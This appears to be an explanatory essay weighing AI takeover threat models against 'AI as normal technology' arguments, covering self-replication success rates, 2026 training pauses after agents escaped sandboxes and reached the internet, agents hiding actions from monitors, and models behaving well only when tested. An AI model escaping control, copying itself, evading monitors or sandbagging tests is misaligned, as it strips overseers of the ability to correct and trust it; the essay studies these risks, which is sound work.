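A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage when the leader can impose its will on everyone else. Suppose the leader is an AI system that runs on 2 per cent of the world's AI chips. Its rivals share the other 98 per cent and use software as good as the leader's was six months ago. The table shows the leader's share of the world's AI work if software capability means useful work per chip.

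| Capability doubles every | Leader's work per chip, compared with rivals | Leader's share of all AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2.8% |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 5.5% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 57% |

If capability doubles every year, the leader is a slightly better competitor, but if it doubles every month, the leader does 57 per cent of the world's work, more than everyone else combined. That share falls to about 4 per cent if rivals steal or rediscover enough to be only one month behind, even though capability still doubles every month.

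The argument over acceleration therefore matters here too. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes a scenario in which China is six months ahead of the United States one night and has fusion power and starships the next morning. Its author doubts this would happen while computing power remains the limiting resource. He contrasts stealth bombers, which left America's enemies with slightly worse planes, with nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks. A self-improving machine might find a technology of the second kind, and then even a modest lead could be decisive.

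The table also doesn't show how a system would get from doing work to having control. A system could do 57 per cent of the world's AI research without controlling the same share of its factories or soldiers, and many optimists think it would fail to gain that control.

### Chips, factories and slow adoption

A machine needs hardware that people own. A model whose weights fill 200 gigabytes needs roughly that much fast memory to run well, which rules out most home computers. The data centres that can run it need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and a new chip factory takes years to build. If a machine disabled the people who provide these things before robots could replace them, it would soon stop working.

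Pessimists reply that a patient machine would wait. It could earn money, pay people to build what it needed, and keep behaving well until it no longer depended on them. The machine's dependence on factories rules out a takeover in an afternoon, but it gives much less protection over ten years unless people use that time to find out what the machine is doing.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known version of the optimists' case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that a capable system has only the power that people and organisations let it have. They would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful than try to give powerful systems the right goals, which is the aim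 of most work on AI safety.

Some researchers expect slow adoption to help prevent a takeover. Electric generators had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Mistakes also make organisations cautious. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

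This slowness gives people time to find ways to control each new use. Few of these require a person to approve every action, which would either make the system useless or lead the person to approve actions without checking them. Engineers can give a system access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically when it crosses a limit. For jobs too fast for people, such as parts of nuclear reactor control, they can build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the rest. These controls partly answer Wiener's worry about human slowness, but they work only where someone knows in advance which limits matter.

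Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a system with a badly wrong goal would ever get an important job. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system would have to do well in many such minor roles before anyone trusted it with a major one.

### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects a recursive self-improvement loop within about a decade, answered that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. No hospital had to approve a large project first. These figures show that people are quick to start consulting AI, but not that they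 are quick to hand it control, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to do.

The group's point about AI companies is harder to answer. These companies have few rules to follow, are skilled at using their own models, and use them as soon as they can. An intelligence explosion would also begin in their research. The safeguard of giving models minor jobs before major ones does not cover this case, because a model works inside the company before any customer has tried it. OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and they could do damage without any outside organisation adopting them.

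The two sides also disagree about whether there is a limit to how fast machines can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data the machines needed. This is a good reply about driving, although teenagers start with years of experience of how objects and people move. It is weaker for drug trials, where even a perfect learner has to wait to see what happens to the patients.

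Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have the help of AI. The AI Futures Project compares this to denying that a jumbo jet is bigger than a person because nobody can define size precisely. A more basic problem is that the claim assumes the AI is helping. If the most capable systems conceal what they know, the people relying on them are worse off than the claim suggests. They could turn to weaker systems they trust more, but the value of that help would depend on how far behind those systems were.

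### Copying itself, and the defenders

A machine that could copy itself onto other people's computers would be much harder to switch off. The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI agents on the separate skills this would take, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. Agents have become much better at many of these tasks in controlled settings, but the institute says they would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage while defenders were watching.

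An attack is considerably less likely to succeed when every stage has to work. Clark describes an experiment in which an AI system found weaknesses in about 80 per cent of attempts, exploited about 53 per cent of those it found, and then copied itself in 88 per cent of those cases. The whole attack therefore worked about 37 per cent of the time. The researchers had given the system ready-made tools for the copying stage.

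Whether such copies would spread depends on the defenders as much as the attacker. Suppose each copy attacks three computers and succeeds 37 per cent of the time. It then makes about 1.1 new copies on average, and the population slowly grows. If defenders remove half the copies before they attack, the average falls to 0.55 and the population dies out. But if each copy can attack 20 computers, defenders have to remove more than 86 per cent of the copies to make the population shrink. Some computers are also better protected than others, so we can learn little about the internet as a whole from one experiment's success rate.

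In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. Their argument relies on defenders having the same tools. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years, and they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. For a time during that change, though, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals and power grids especially exposed.

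AI can find software flaws very quickly, but people still have to release the repairs and install them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, while its AI agents were testing the company's defences. Attackers could have used the flaw, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they released corrected versions only after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

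### Losing control without a takeover

All these defences are designed to stop an attacker. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no machine tried to take it. Butler had feared something similar, but his machines needed people to tend them, while the machines in this paper need people less and less.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People influence these systems directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but they think people have more influence because the systems need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. People can buy coffee because they earn money doing work that someone else needs, and if AI does that work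 more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere.

States have depended on people for taxes, labour and soldiers, which gave even selfish rulers a reason to educate them and sometimes to extend their rights. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that destroyed its followers would usually disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

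The paper argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. This would make it harder for people to use one of these systems to repair another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. Firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Once people expected a profession to disappear, fewer would train for it, which would make the machines more necessary.

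Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and pays 60 of them in wages, and AI then makes the economy ten times larger. If wages fall to 9 per cent of the total, workers receive 90 units, which is 50 per cent more than before, so their loss is only relative. If wages fall to 3 per cent, workers receive 30 units, which is an absolute loss, and they may also have to bid against AI companies for land and energy.

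In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. Narayanan and Kapoor report that American unemployment is below 5 per cent and that wages are rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. This counts against claims of sudden mass unemployment, but the early years of gradual disempowerment could look the same.

The argument does not show that the outcome is inevitable. People could receive income from shares or from the state instead of wages. A government that does not depend on its citizens' labour may still serve them, as Norway's has since it found oil, although Norway was already a democracy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume technology will keep advancing while people lose their influence. Strikes, political upheaval or collapsing demand might interrupt that progress if enough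 people lost their incomes. An upheaval could also do great harm, but it would differ from a smooth loss of human influence.

Much of the disagreement is about what markets reward. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep people in control because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. But they also discuss social media, where competition favoured more intensive recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. A car crash is visible at once and easy to trace to a company, while the harms of social media are hard to trace. A slow loss of human influence would be even harder to trace, so their comparison supports Kulveit and colleagues on this question.

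Making each AI system obedient would not solve the problem. A system that did exactly what its company wanted could still help the company replace its staff and lobby against anyone who objected. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

### What the pauses of 2026 tested

Developers showed in 2026 that they could still halt training. In August Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some training that summer and stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

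During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. METR and the safety group Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

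These pauses are evidence for the optimists. The companies noticed a problem, stopped valuable work, and kept control of their computers throughout. But an 11-day pause costs far less than a year-long one, particularly if competitors carry on. Stopping its own training is also much easier for a company than withdrawing systems that hospitals, banks and governments have come to depend on. And the pause did not test whether people could stop a machine that had prepared for them to try.

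Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the problem of competition in a September essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it. Only the other two would relieve the pressure to race, and no company can carry them out alone.

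Later that month, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. None of these four promises requires a company to slow down. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance, and does not specify what auditors must test.

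CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to aim for a first review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A useful early test will be whether an auditor publishes a finding that its client would have preferred to keep private.

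### Using AI to repair AI

Optimists also hope that faster AI research will make AI safer, since machines can work on safety as well as capability. Anthropic's agents had already outperformed two human researchers on a problem about supervising stronger models. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had repaired alignment failures, cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. If such repairs keep pace with new models, the people responsible for safety need not fall behind as research speeds up.

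But this kind of repair requires a failure that someone can detect. Suppose a model has 100 faults, tests reveal 90 of them, and automated researchers repair all 90. The model now passes every test but still has the ten faults that the tests cannot detect. If the model has learned to behave well only when it recognises a test, that fault will probably be among the ten.

The automated researchers may also share the faults they are looking for, especially if they are copies or close relatives of the model they are repairing. People can reduce this risk by using models from different developers, planting faults to see how many the researchers find, and keeping the final tests where the researchers can't access them. These precautions take time, and a developer that expects a rival to catch up within months will be tempted to skip them.
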